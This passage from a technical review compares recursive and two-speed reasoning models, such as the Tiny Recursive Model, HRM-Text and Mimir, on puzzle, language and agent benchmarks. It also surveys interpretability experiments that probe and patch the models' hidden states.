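The puzzle *x* appears only in the first formula, and whether it is present determines which job the network does. Each segment has three cycles of seven updates, and each update uses two layers, for a total of 42 layers. The first two cycles run without a gradient. In the third, the gradient passes back through all seven updates, whereas the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's gradient covers only the last two. The next segment starts from the new answer and notes.

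The rule for deciding when to stop is also simpler. The model learns to predict only whether its current answer is correct, so training no longer needs a second forward pass to estimate the value of continuing.

The Tiny Recursive Model scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It also led by 85.3% to 74.5% on mazes, 44.6% to 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% to 5.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau used two versions of the network to get these results. The Sudoku version, which scored 0% on mazes, replaces attention with a fixed-size layer that connects all the cells.

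The table shows how Sudoku accuracy changed with single alterations to the model.

| Version | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| With the original stopping method | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| No running average of the weights | 79.9% |
| Four layers, three updates of the notes per cycle | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
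| With attention | 74.7% |
| Two cycles, two updates of the notes in each | 73.7% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Gradient through the last two updates only | 56.5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |

The way the gradient is computed matters most. With the old shortcut, the new model did barely better than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. More repetition also helped, up to a point. Accuracy rose from 63.2% at 7 layers per segment to 81.9% at 20, but fell slightly beyond 42.

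Using separate networks for the two jobs lowered accuracy by five points, but it also doubled the number of parameters, and larger networks generally did worse here, probably because 1,000 puzzles are too few to train them. Differences of this size also depend on when training stops. When Glass and colleagues trained the model twice with a slightly different recipe, accuracy peaked at 88.4% in one run and 88.1% in the other, but fell to 70.0% and 84.6% by the end of training.

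Going from two states to one lowered the score by 15.5 points, which favours the original design. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to a single state having to hold both the answer and the notes in the same numbers. On this account, the model needs two kinds of memory, but neither has to contain a plan. However, the one-state version also lost the difference in speed, since the two-state model normally updates the answer only once for every six updates of the notes.

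### Do the states settle?

The old gradient shortcut assumes that the states have reached a fixed point, but the Hierarchical Reasoning Model applies it after only four updates. Jolicoeur-Martineau also objects to the evidence for this assumption, a plot from a run with many more updates than Wang and colleagues used in their benchmark experiments. Even in that run, the slow state was still changing at every step, and the fast state was far from settled when the shortcut would apply.

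Settling at a fixed point doesn't seem necessary. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the ordinary updates with a procedure that searches for one, training slowed and accuracy fell.

Later work confirms that limiting the gradient to very few steps lowers scores, though covering every step isn't always best. Gao and colleagues trained a network that loops eight times and varied how many of the loops the gradient covered. On ARC-AGI-1, the network scored 22.5% when the gradient covered one loop, about 39% when it covered four to six, and 36.25% when it covered all eight.

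Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, found an even larger effect on arithmetic puzzles where the model must restore missing operators. Two versions passed the gradient through the same number of updates, but at different points in the loops. On puzzles whose results were larger than any in training, one version scored 71.2% and the other 17.9%. Each version had only one training run, so the exact gap may not hold. Still, how researchers train the recursion can change the score far more than splitting it into two modules does.

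### Getting stuck on a wrong answer

Ren and Liu examined the fixed-point question in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026). They gave the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Sudokus with a single blank row or even a single blank cell. It reached the answer and kept it only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it solved the puzzle in the first segments and then changed the correct solution, and sometimes it never found the one missing digit. The architecture doesn't protect the given digits, so the model can overwrite those too.

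A proposed explanation is that the model had trained only on very hard puzzles, with every segment trained to produce the full solution directly, so it had little practice at completing nearly solved grids or leaving solved ones unchanged. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles, with some blanks filled in, removed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, it typically dropped at first, stayed level for many segments, and then either suddenly fell to zero or never reached it. Ren and Liu traced this to multiple fixed points. Besides the correct solution, the model's state can settle on a wrong grid with few conflicts, where any small change would add more. When they started the state closer to the correct fixed point than to the wrong one, the model solved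 the puzzle in one or two segments. Otherwise, the state stayed at the wrong fixed point for a long time or forever.

Two remedies gave the model more attempts at each puzzle. One swapped the digits around to make nine equivalent puzzles and took a vote among the answers. The other took a vote among the answers from ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. Both votes counted only answers from runs that the model's own stopping rule had ended.

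| Method | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% |
| Easier training puzzles | 59.9% |
| Vote among saved copies | 64.2% |
| Vote among relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Both votes | 85.4% |
| Both votes and easier training puzzles | 96.9% |

Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku doesn't change its logic, so a solver with a general method should do equally well on both versions. The model's gain from relabelling the digits is therefore good evidence that it lacks such a method. Ren and Liu conclude that the model guesses rather than reasons.

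That word is a little harsh, since conventional solvers also have to guess and backtrack on these puzzles. But the Hierarchical Reasoning Model lacks a reliable way to abandon a bad guess. This also counts against the idea that the slow module directs the strategy, since a working planner should notice a dead end and try something else. However, as Rodrigues and Kang point out, Ren and Liu didn't examine what the separate modules encode or test whether the patterns they found cause the model's behaviour.

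### Adding randomness

If runs fail because they get stuck, random disturbances should free some of them. Ren and Liu had tried adding noise directly to the model's state, but this helped only occasionally. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, had more success with the Tiny Recursive Model. They ran the trained network many times on the same puzzle, added noise before each segment, and kept the answer most likely to be correct according to the network's stopping estimate. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.28% to 98.75% without any change to the weights, so the network could already solve most of the puzzles it had been failing.

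On one puzzle that the ordinary model had failed, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed near the same wrong answer and 8 reached the correct one. A single longer run was much less effective than many noisy ones. On a set of five kinds of pencil puzzle, one run of 1,600 segments solved 69.4%, while 100 noisy runs of 16 segments each, with the same total computation, solved 89.8%.

The noise helps only if there is a way to pick out the good runs. On a separate validation set, choosing one of 100 runs at random gave the correct answer 80.0% of the time, the same as a single run. The most common answer was right 86.2% of the time, and the answer with the highest stopping estimate was right 94.6% of the time. In 96.0% of cases, at least one run was correct. Sghaier and colleagues built a search from two parts, a network that proposes solutions and a stopping estimate used to choose among them. The two speeds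 don't explain the gain, because the ordinary model in the comparison has them too.

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness to training as well. Its model, GRAM, adds a random vector to the slow state at each slow update and learns both the direction and the size of this disturbance. Training uses a variational lower bound like the one for plan variables. One part of the system is given the solution and generates helpful disturbances, and another learns to produce similar ones from the current state alone.

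GRAM outperformed the deterministic models on Sudoku and ARC-AGI even when it drew only one sample per puzzle, so choosing among several answers can't explain that part of the gain. Baek and colleagues suggest that the random paths act like extra training data. However, GRAM also learns which way to push the state and uses a different loss, so randomness may not be the only cause.

### Which part of the hierarchy helps on Sudoku

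The original hierarchy gives its two modules separate weights, separate states, and different update rates, and it computes its output from the slow state alone. Most tests so far have removed several of these features at once.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested the effect of separate weights by comparing modules that shared weights with modules that didn't, keeping the total number of parameters the same. Shared weights did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate weights did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. The two were almost equal on arithmetic. Separate weights brought no consistent benefit. They conclude more broadly that explicit hierarchy isn't needed, but both versions in this test, like their final model, still had a fast state and a slow one.

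Glass and colleagues examined the other features. Their model has one network and one state of 512 numbers per cell, and each number changes at its own rate. In simplified form, the update is

*s* ← (1 − *a*) *s* + *a* f(*s* + *x*).

Each number in the state has an update rate *a*, ranging from 1, where the new value replaces the old one completely, to 1/49, where the number keeps 48/49 of its old value. The output network reads only the slower half of the numbers. The model has the same number of parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model and makes as many network calls. The results are averages of two runs on Sudoku-Extreme.

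| Version | Training puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers replaced at every update | 99.3% | 55.0% |
| One medium rate for all numbers | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| Mixed rates, output reads everything | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| Mixed rates, output reads the slow half | 95.6% | 91.2% |

Slower change alone accounts for 27 of the 36 points between the first and last rows. Giving different numbers different speeds adds the other nine, and about half of that gain depends on reading the answer from the slow half of the numbers. Having two speeds therefore helps on this task, although it did not appear to help in the ARC-AGI tests.

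The first column suggests why. The version without slow change solved almost every training puzzle but only about half of the new ones, so it had memorised much of its training set. A slow state makes memorising harder because a new result affects the output only gradually, over many updates. Glass and colleagues attribute the same role to the slow answer state in the Tiny Recursive Model. These results can be explained without assuming that the slow state contains a strategy.

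Neri and colleagues tested the opposite change, adding a state to each of three recursive models. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model went from two states to three, and the Universal Reasoning Model went from one to two. They found no consistent benefit on ARC-AGI-1, but they trained the models so little that every version solved almost no tasks, so it remains unclear whether an extra state helps.

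### Two experiments that would settle more

ARC Prize's strongest result doesn't separate repetition from feedback, because each additional segment added both another pass through the network and another loss. A cleaner test would run two copies of a model for 16 segments on every training puzzle. One copy would receive a loss after each segment and the other only after the last, with the same total number of weight updates. Repetition would be the main cause if the second copy did nearly as well, and frequent feedback would be if it did much worse.

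To test what the two speeds contribute, researchers could train Glass and colleagues' four versions on the full set of 3.8 million Sudokus, which is too large for such a small network to memorise. If the slow state only prevents memorising, all four should solve about the same share of new puzzles. If the version with mixed rates and a slow output kept its lead, the slow state would be helping to solve the puzzles, and researchers would have reason to look inside it for a plan.

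## Whether two-speed recurrence carries over to language and agents

Success on puzzles doesn't show whether two speeds help with language. A two-speed network would first have to predict text well enough to answer questions, then write longer text, such as a summary or a program, where many outputs are acceptable. To work as an agent, it would also have to act over many steps and respond to what happens. Several groups have now trained two-speed language models, but the evidence on agents comes from a small maze solver.

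### From grids to text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, turned the puzzle solver into a language model with one billion parameters. Training took 46 hours on 16 processors and cost about $1,500. For each token, the low-level module L runs three times and the high-level module H once, and then the cycle repeats:

L L L H L L L H

Each module has 16 layers, so every token passes through 8 × 16 = 128 layers, but the network stores only 32. The output network still reads H's final state.

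In the language model, however, H's state starts as the embedded text, and L receives information about the text only through H. In the puzzle solver, L received the input, and H received information about it only through L. The language model also drops the learned stopping rule and the repeated segments with a loss after each one. Those repeated segments produced most of the gain on ARC-AGI, so a gain on text needs a different explanation, such as the extra passes through the layers.

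H is also slow here only in comparison with L. It restarts from the embedding at every token position and updates twice before the model chooses the next token, so it changes more often than the words do. If the model formed a plan for a whole sentence, later tokens could reach that plan only through attention or through the words already written, as in an ordinary transformer.

### Four changes to training

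Repeating layers this many times can make training unstable, and two of the changes address that. The first is MagicNorm. Each transformer layer adds its results to a running vector, which can grow with every addition. Designers control this with normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Rescaling the running vector after every addition (PostNorm) keeps it bounded but can weaken the gradient as it passes back through many layers. Rescaling only the input to each component (PreNorm) preserves the gradient but lets the running vector grow.

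MagicNorm uses PreNorm inside each module and rescales the running vector once, as it leaves the module. If each of the 128 layers added two vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the total would reach a length of about 16 without rescaling. A single module adds only 32 of these vectors, so the length stays below 6 before the next rescaling.

The second change is to pass the gradient back through more module runs as training proceeds. At first it covers only the last two runs, as in the puzzle solver, and the window then grows steadily to the last five (H L L L H). When Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the window to all eight runs, gradients were occasionally far larger than usual. The number of H cycles contributed more to the spread in gradient sizes than the number of L steps did.

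The other two changes concern the training examples, which all pair an instruction with a response. The loss covers only the response, so the model isn't trained to predict instructions. Within the instruction, every token can attend to every other token, including later ones. In the ages problem, "Chenny is 10" comes before the question about Anne. An ordinary language model has to process that sentence without access to the question, whereas HRM-Text can use the question when processing it. HRM-Text still writes its response from left to right.

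### How much the architecture adds

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested these changes in steps, giving every version the same training computation. The plain transformer needs less computation per token, so it trained on about 170 billion tokens, while the two-speed model trained on about 60 billion. In the results below, MATH consists of competition problems, DROP of questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic, and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions.

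| Network | Loss covers | Attention within the instruction | GSM8K | MATH | DROP | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | all text | earlier tokens | 48.4% | 35.4% | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| Transformer | response | earlier tokens | 69.8% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | response | all tokens | 75.1% | 48.4% | 75.3% | 83.6% |
| Two-speed | all text | earlier tokens | 66.2% | 44.3% | 42.7% | 56.0% |
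| Two-speed | response | earlier tokens | 79.9% | 54.2% | 62.4% | 67.3% |
| Two-speed | response | all tokens | 84.5% | 56.2% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

On GSM8K, the new loss and the wider attention raise the plain transformer from 48.4% to 75.1% without changing its architecture. Switching to the two-speed network adds 9.5 points. Counted this way, the architecture accounts for about a quarter of the total gain.

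The architecture's share of the gain depends on the order of the changes, though, because their effects overlap. Changing the architecture first raises the score from 48.4% to 66.2%, a gain of 17.8 points, and the other two changes then add 18.3. The architecture's share is therefore between a quarter and a half. The smaller figure is more useful to someone who would make the other two changes anyway.

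The plain transformer probably reasons better than the first row suggests. Guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the model's 39.9% on BoolQ suggests that it often failed to give a proper answer. Training on responses alone would fix that quickly.

### Comparisons with the same training computation

A transformer that runs once is a weak baseline for a network that runs its modules eight times, so the paper also compares HRM-Text with larger transformers and other recurrent designs, again at roughly equal training computation. The recurrent designs include a looped transformer with a single state and RINS, which repeats only part of its network. Their scores on DROP were as follows.

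| Model | Parameters | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed (HRM-Text) | 1 billion | 82.2% |
| RINS | 1 billion | 79.9% |
| Deeper transformer | 3 billion | 77.0% |
| Looped transformer | 1 billion | 76.2% |
| Plain transformer | 1 billion | 75.3% |
| Wider transformer | 3 billion | 74.0% |

The two-speed model's lead over the looped transformer is the best evidence so far that its structure helps with text. But HRM-Text's developers ran the comparison themselves and gave no results from repeated runs. The single-speed RINS also came within 2.3 points of the two-speed model. Matching training computation doesn't equalize the computation needed to run the models, since HRM-Text uses about four times as much per token as a plain transformer of its size.

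Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried sharing one set of weights between H and L, as the Tiny Recursive Model does. For a given number of parameters, sharing doubles the computation per update, because every update uses the whole network instead of half of it. To compensate at one billion parameters, they shortened the schedule to L H L H. Training became unstable, and the model scored 67.6% on GSM8K. A shared-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters kept the full schedule and trained stably. It scored 78.5%, and a two-module model of the same size scored 78.4% with half the computation. The instability may therefore come from the shorter schedule, as they suspect, rather than from sharing itself.

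An independent test of the shared-weight version is less favourable to hierarchy. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports that adding fast and slow updates to a looped language model raised scores by more than one point on three benchmarks and lowered them by more than one point on three others. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell substantially. The test didn't cover separate H and L modules like those in HRM-Text, which were still under evaluation.

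In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule in a model that answers questions about images, built on HRM-Text's code, and trained each version from scratch. L H L H and L L L H both use four module runs, but L H L H did better on all five tests, including 65.1% against 60.4% on questions about charts. Its two modules update equally often, so a speed difference can't explain its advantage. The advantage may come from feedback, because L never receives an updated state from H in L L L H. The full schedule of eight runs did best, with twice the computation. None of these experiments compares a two-speed schedule with an equal-speed one while holding both computation and feedback fixed.

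### What the training data contribute

HRM-Text was trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, some of them repeated, while Olmo 3 7B, an ordinary model, was trained on about 6 trillion. HRM-Text still scored higher than Olmo on GSM8K (84.5% to 75.5%), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge (60.7% to 65.8%).

Most of that efficiency doesn't depend on two-speed recurrence. The plain one-billion-parameter transformer, trained with the same loss and attention, scored 75.1% on GSM8K, nearly matching Olmo. Instruction data give a small model direct practice at answering questions, while much of ordinary pretraining is on general text. Some of the responses in the instruction data are synthetic, and the $1,500 excludes the cost of training the models that generated them.

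Such data also raise the risk that test questions appear in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for sequences of 13 or 20 tokens that the benchmarks shared with the training text. They checked whether the model did unusually well on questions with a lot of overlap and unusually badly on the rest. Only DROP showed a significant effect, and only with 13-token matches. The model scored 85.5% on the questions with the most overlap and 81.1% on those with none, so copied questions explain little of its score. This check wouldn't detect paraphrased questions, or the benefit of practising thousands of questions in the same format.

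The data also limit what HRM-Text can show about hidden reasoning. The researchers removed long passages of reasoning between special "think" markers so that the model would rely on its internal computation. But they kept ordinary worked solutions, and a tag at the start of each instruction sets whether the model writes one or gives only the answer. HRM-Text can therefore write an intermediate step, such as 10 − 4 = 6, and read it back before continuing. Its math scores come from hidden computation and written steps together, and the paper doesn't report how GSM8K accuracy changes when the model gives only the answer.

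Qian and colleagues come closer to separating the two. Their model usually gave short answers without written reasoning. Asking it to write out its reasoning left its scores on mathematics and reasoning tasks about the same or slightly higher, but lowered its accuracy on questions it could answer directly. This suggests that the hidden passes help the model answer image questions, but not that they contain a plan.

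### Single-level looped models

Huginn and Ouro are language models that repeat their layers without dividing them into fast and slow modules. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 0.8 trillion tokens. Ouro comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 7.7 trillion tokens.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes how Ouro works. The smaller version applies a stack of 24 layers up to four times per token. After each pass, the model predicts the next token and estimates whether it should stop. Training combines the losses from all the passes and encourages the model to use a range of depths. A second stage freezes the language model and trains only the stopping rule, based on how much one more pass would help.

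In the HRM-Text paper's comparison, Huginn scored 34.6% on GSM8K and Ouro 1.4B scored 78.9%, both below HRM-Text's 84.5%. The three models were trained on very different data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of a second recurrence speed.

Benchmark scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. The same paper reports a MATH score of 22.4% for Ouro 1.4B, 34 points behind HRM-Text. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) retested both models in *Mimir* and found a gap of only 4 points, with Ouro at 51.6%. Ouro's GSM8K score, however, fell from 78.9% to 63.5%. These changes are larger than the gain from the two-speed architecture in the matched experiment.

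### From short answers to longer writing

Most of HRM-Text's benchmarks require a choice, a short phrase or a solution with one correct result. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues also tested the model on longer outputs. It scored 0% on HumanEval, which tests the ability to write short programs. Its summaries of government reports matched the wording of the reference summaries less closely than those of any other model in their comparison.

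The architecture doesn't seem to be the cause. The same team, mostly from the University of Southern Denmark, built Mimir, a 1.78-billion-parameter model with the same two-speed design. HRM-Text's training data consisted largely of multiple-choice tasks, so the team added much more free writing, along with code, Danish text and conversations. The second version, Mimir v1.5, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, and its summaries matched the references better than those of any other model tested.

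It averaged 77.8% on seven English benchmarks, slightly above the 77.1% of Qwen 3.5 9B, an ordinary model about five times as large. On mathematics and code, it averaged 71.1%, compared with 85.8% for Qwen. It also scored lower than HRM-Text on MATH, 48.4% to 56.0%.

Mimir shows that a two-speed model can write programs, summaries and translations, but the team didn't train a plain or looped transformer on the same data, so it's unclear whether the second speed improves the results. Mimir also used far more computation than HRM-Text. Its first version alone trained for about 8,000 processor hours, compared with HRM-Text's 736 on an older type of processor.

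A smaller attempt was less successful. In *CosmicFish-HRM*, Lakkapragada (2026) put H and L modules between two ordinary stacks of layers in a language model with 83 million parameters. The model learns how many rounds to run, up to 16. On three benchmarks it did no better than ordinary models of similar size, including an earlier CosmicFish model without the modules. Lakkapragada expects the design to help in larger models, but hasn't tested this.

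The number of rounds varied by input but didn't reliably follow difficulty. The model used 8.4 rounds on a well-known trick question about the price of a bat and a ball, and 2.8 to complete "The capital of France is". But a version trained to follow instructions used 15 rounds per token to reply to "Hello" and 5.8 to add 1 and 2.

### Changing the schedule after training

If H set a strategy and L carried it out, changing the number of H updates might hurt performance more than changing the number of L steps. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues found this pattern in the first version of Mimir by keeping its weights fixed and changing only the schedule at test time. ARC-C is a multiple-choice science test. The last column shows how often the model corrected a faulty Danish sentence exactly.

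| Schedule | ARC-C | GSM8K | Danish correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L H L H | 37.3% | 46.6% | 65.6% |
| L L H L L H | 70.8% | 81.1% | 84.6% |
| L L L H L L L H (used in training) | 80.0% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| L L L L H L L L L H | 79.7% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| L L L L L H L L L L L H | 80.4% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| L L L H | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L L L H L L L H L L L H | 74.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Changing the number of L steps lowers accuracy gradually, although accuracy drops a lot with only one step per cycle. Removing an H update breaks the model completely. Adding an H update leaves multiple-choice accuracy fairly high but ruins free writing, and the model fails to produce a readable answer to 99.3% of GSM8K problems. Errors can build up in free writing because each token becomes input for the next, whereas a multiple-choice answer takes only one token.

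The amount of computation can't explain the pattern, because the schedules L H L H and L L L H both run four modules, but only L L L H fails completely. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues conclude that this checkpoint has specialised to the number of H updates it used in training, not that two updates are necessary in general.

That reading is safer than treating H as the planner, because the output network takes only H's state as input. In training, that state always came from H's second update. Changing the number of L steps doesn't alter this, but changing the number of H updates gives the output network a state it wasn't trained to decode. The model could therefore break in this way even if H held only a draft of the next token. A model trained with a varying number of H updates would be a better test, because its output network would learn to decode H's state after each of them.

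Qian and colleagues changed their image model's schedule in the same way. A single H update again reduced accuracy to almost nothing, but adding a third cycle, and with it an extra H update, lowered accuracy on one general test only from 63.5% to 58.2%. Their tests mostly require short answers, so this milder effect fits Mimir's multiple-choice results. Cutting L to one step per cycle lowered accuracy on the same general test to 29.4%, so L's schedule can matter more than an extra H update.

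### From text to action

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, used reinforcement learning to train a two-speed network of about 541,000 parameters to walk through mazes whose doors open and close at random. The network received a reward for reaching the goal and a small penalty for walking into obstacles. After training, it reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, including in mazes it hadn't seen, and its routes were close to the shortest possible.

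This network can carry both states over from one move to the next, a kind of persistence that HRM-Text lacks. In four of five runs in the random mazes, agents that carried their states over learned faster than agents that started each move from a fixed random state. The carried-over states also changed less during each move, especially when no door had opened or closed.

Dang and Rawlinson take this as evidence that the states contain a path to the goal. The states could equally contain a map of the maze, which also stays mostly the same between moves. The agent sees the entire maze at every move, so it can work out a new route each time. Agents without carried states also learned the task. Training didn't directly reward saving information for later, since no gradient passed from one move back to earlier ones. The study also didn't compare the agent with an ordinary or single-speed network.

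For tool use, the closest evidence comes from single-speed models. Popescu and colleagues tested Ouro, as well as Llama and OLMo models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. After the same training on tool use, the looped Llama got 32.9% right on a standard test of calling software functions, and the original got 21.4%. The looped OLMo scored 41.8% and the original 39.1%. The looped versions use more computation per token, and the conversion involved extra training, so looping may not account for all of the improvement.

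Running the same model with different numbers of passes gives cleaner evidence. In one task, Ouro had to call one function to turn a list of numbers into text, then give the result to a second function. With one pass, it named a function that didn't exist and left out the second call. With three passes, it wrote both calls correctly and connected them in the right order. More passes generally helped most when a task needed several calls.

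In all of these tests, the model writes its calls in a single turn and never has to recover from a failed one. Each pass through Mimir's training data includes 6.7 billion tokens of tool use, but none of the model's 20 benchmarks tests tool use. There appears to be no published test of a two-speed language model on tool use or on long tasks.

For the Lisbon agent, such a test would have to show whether the Monday deadline still affects the thirtieth click. In HRM-Text and Mimir, H resets at every token, so the deadline would have to be recovered through attention or written text. HRM-Agent can carry its state between actions, but its routes average only about ten moves and the goal remains visible throughout.

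## Reading plans out of hidden states

Dang and Rawlinson's maze agent carried its hidden states from one move to the next, but their measurements couldn't show whether the states held a route or only a map. To answer a question like this, researchers have to recover what a state contains and then show that the network uses it. They have become fairly good at the first step, but the second has been much harder.

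### Four methods on one Sudoku

Suppose the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is partway through a Sudoku. Its draft has a 4 in the top right corner, where the answer is 6, and another 4 in the same row. Researchers want to know whether the model's states encode this clash and whether that affects what the model does next.

The simplest method is to decode the unfinished state. The output network normally turns the last H state into a grid, but researchers can apply it after any segment. Here the decoded grid would show the wrong 4. It couldn't show an aim such as "fix the top row next", because the network can only produce a grid.

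A probe can test whether a hidden state contains information that the output network doesn't express. Researchers save the hidden-state vector **z** for each of thousands of cells and label each cell by whether its digit clashes with another in its row. They then fit a weight vector **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **z** + *b* is positive for cells with a clash and negative for the rest. If the fitted probe also separates the cells in new puzzles, the state contains the information, though the network may not use it.

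Ablation and patching change the state while the model runs. Researchers might set the H state to zero, or replace it with the H state from another puzzle whose corner holds a 9. If the model puts a 9 in the corner after the replacement, the H state was carrying the digit.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a state into parts without anyone specifying what to look for. It is a small extra network that approximates a cell's 512 numbers as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, from a dictionary of perhaps 2,048. Training minimises

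‖**z** − **ẑ**‖² + λ Σ |*a*ᵢ|,

where **ẑ** is the approximation, *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and λ sets how heavily the second term counts. That term pushes most strengths to zero, so each cell uses only a few features. Ideally, one feature would be active only in cells with a clash. Researchers could then delete it, rebuild the state without it and see whether the model stops repairing clashes.

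### Watching the draft change

Wang and colleagues decoded the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's states at successive steps. On mazes, several routes seemed to appear at once, then the blocked ones disappeared and a single outline formed. On Sudoku, the changes in the digits resembled a depth-first search, in which a solver follows one guess until it fails and then backtracks. On ARC-AGI, the model made small corrections until it reached an answer. Wang and colleagues present these observations as a preliminary look at how the model solves problems.

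Decoded states are easy to overinterpret. If a digit changes from 4 to 6 and back, the solver may have abandoned a guess, or its state may have drifted between two wrong grids. Training also pushes every segment to produce the complete solution, so a decoded state will look like a draft whatever else it contains. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that much of the final solution's structure is already visible after the first step. Miyanishi and Morimura treat this only as a guide to where to look, because it doesn't show which cells influence later updates.

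Rodrigues and Kang tracked the H state on 200 Sudokus. On the 93 that the model solved, the size of each change in the state fell from about 3.0 to 0.09, while on the others the state kept oscillating. An observer could therefore guess that a run was failing without knowing what the state meant.

### Erasing and swapping states

Rodrigues and Kang also compared the released model with networks that have no hierarchy. An eight-layer transformer that repeatedly updates a single state solved 51.4% of 500 hard Sudokus, slightly more than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. A transformer that ran only once solved almost none. The lead over the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is unreliable, because 51.4% was the best result among several saved copies of the network, all scored on the same 500 puzzles. Two training epochs later, the network solved only 25.4%. The comparison still shows that a network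 can reach this accuracy without a second module.

The two modules make the model easier to experiment on, since researchers can alter one module's state without altering the other's. The table shows how interventions changed the percentage of Sudoku cells the model filled in correctly, which is about 80% without intervention.

| Intervention | H state | L state |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in every segment | −19.3 points | −19.3 points |
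| Set to zero once | −6.8 (first segment) to −26.0 (last) | at most −1.0 |
| Frozen from near the start | −9.1 | almost no change |
| Replaced in the last segment with the state from another puzzle | −66.7 | −0.1 |

The model evidently depends on both states, but it recovers quickly after losing the L state once, because the L module receives the H state and the puzzle and can rebuild its own state from them. The H state is harder to replace late in a run, when it holds many segments of accumulated work. But the size of a drop is only a rough measure of what a state contains, since zeroing the H state once, in the last segment, did more damage than zeroing it in every segment.

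Swapping in another puzzle's H state gave the clearest result. The model's output moved towards that puzzle's constraints and even overwrote some of the digits given in its own puzzle. Only about 12% of cells were still correct. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11% of cells, so the model was probably writing out something close to the other puzzle's solution.

This is strong evidence that the H state carries the draft, but the result would be the same whether or not there were also a plan for which cells to work on next.

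On mazes, swapping and zeroing point to different states as important. Swapping in another maze's L state ruined about half of the routes, whereas zeroing the L state in a single segment never lowered the share of valid routes by more than 4.5 points. Zeroing the H state in the last segment lowered it by 38.5 points. The model can rebuild a blank L state from the maze, but an L state containing the wrong route leads it astray. The H state matters most at the end because the output network reads it. The model also has little time to plan on these mazes, since the share of valid routes rose from 24.7% to 88.7% after one more segment and then levelled off near 93%.

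Miyanishi and Morimura added noise to one Sudoku cell's vector and measured what share of the resulting change stayed in that cell's neighbourhood. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, about 37% of the change within the H state stayed inside the same 3 × 3 box, compared with 11% expected by chance. If the H state held a broad strategy and the L state handled details, changes to the H state should have spread widely instead.

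The contrast was sharper in the Tiny Recursive Model on mazes, where 58% of the change within the slow state stayed within one step along the path, compared with 3.2% for the fast state. Local changes spread further over repeated cycles, so the model may assemble a global solution from many local updates. The results don't support the idea that the slow state processes the whole puzzle while the fast state fills in the details, though a route could still be a plan even if each cell stored only its own part of it.

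### Information that the model may not use

After the first segment, Rodrigues and Kang's probes could tell from the H state, with about 74% accuracy, whether a cell's digit clashed with its row, column or box. By the last segment, accuracy had risen to about 88%. The probes worked equally well on the L state, even though swapping that state barely affected Sudoku performance. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where the model stores the information it uses.

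The weight vectors of the three clash probes also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The probes seem to detect a general signal that something is wrong with the cell, rather than a separate signal for each rule.

To test whether the model uses this signal, Rodrigues and Kang removed it from the state:

**z** ← **z** − (**z** · **w**) **w**,

where **w** is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. In the example, the probe could no longer tell that the 4 in the corner clashes with the other 4. If the model relied on this direction to repair clashes, its accuracy should have fallen. Instead, removing the direction did no more harm than removing a random one.

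The result shows that the probe's direction has no special importance, but the model may still detect clashes in another way. The test removes one direction out of 512, and the same information may be available along others. Probes for the same fact, trained from different random starting points, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.71, which suggests that the fact can be read from several directions.

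Sparse autoencoders might have found better units. Rodrigues and Kang deleted the 50 most active features and compared the damage with that from deleting 50 random ones. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with two newly trained models. In one, the gradient covered every update within a segment instead of only the last two.

| Test | 50 most active features | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|
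| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.6 points | −3.4 points |
| Mazes, valid routes | −3.0 | −3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Sudoku, newly trained, usual gradient | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Sudoku, newly trained, full gradient within segments | −29.6 | −29.6 |

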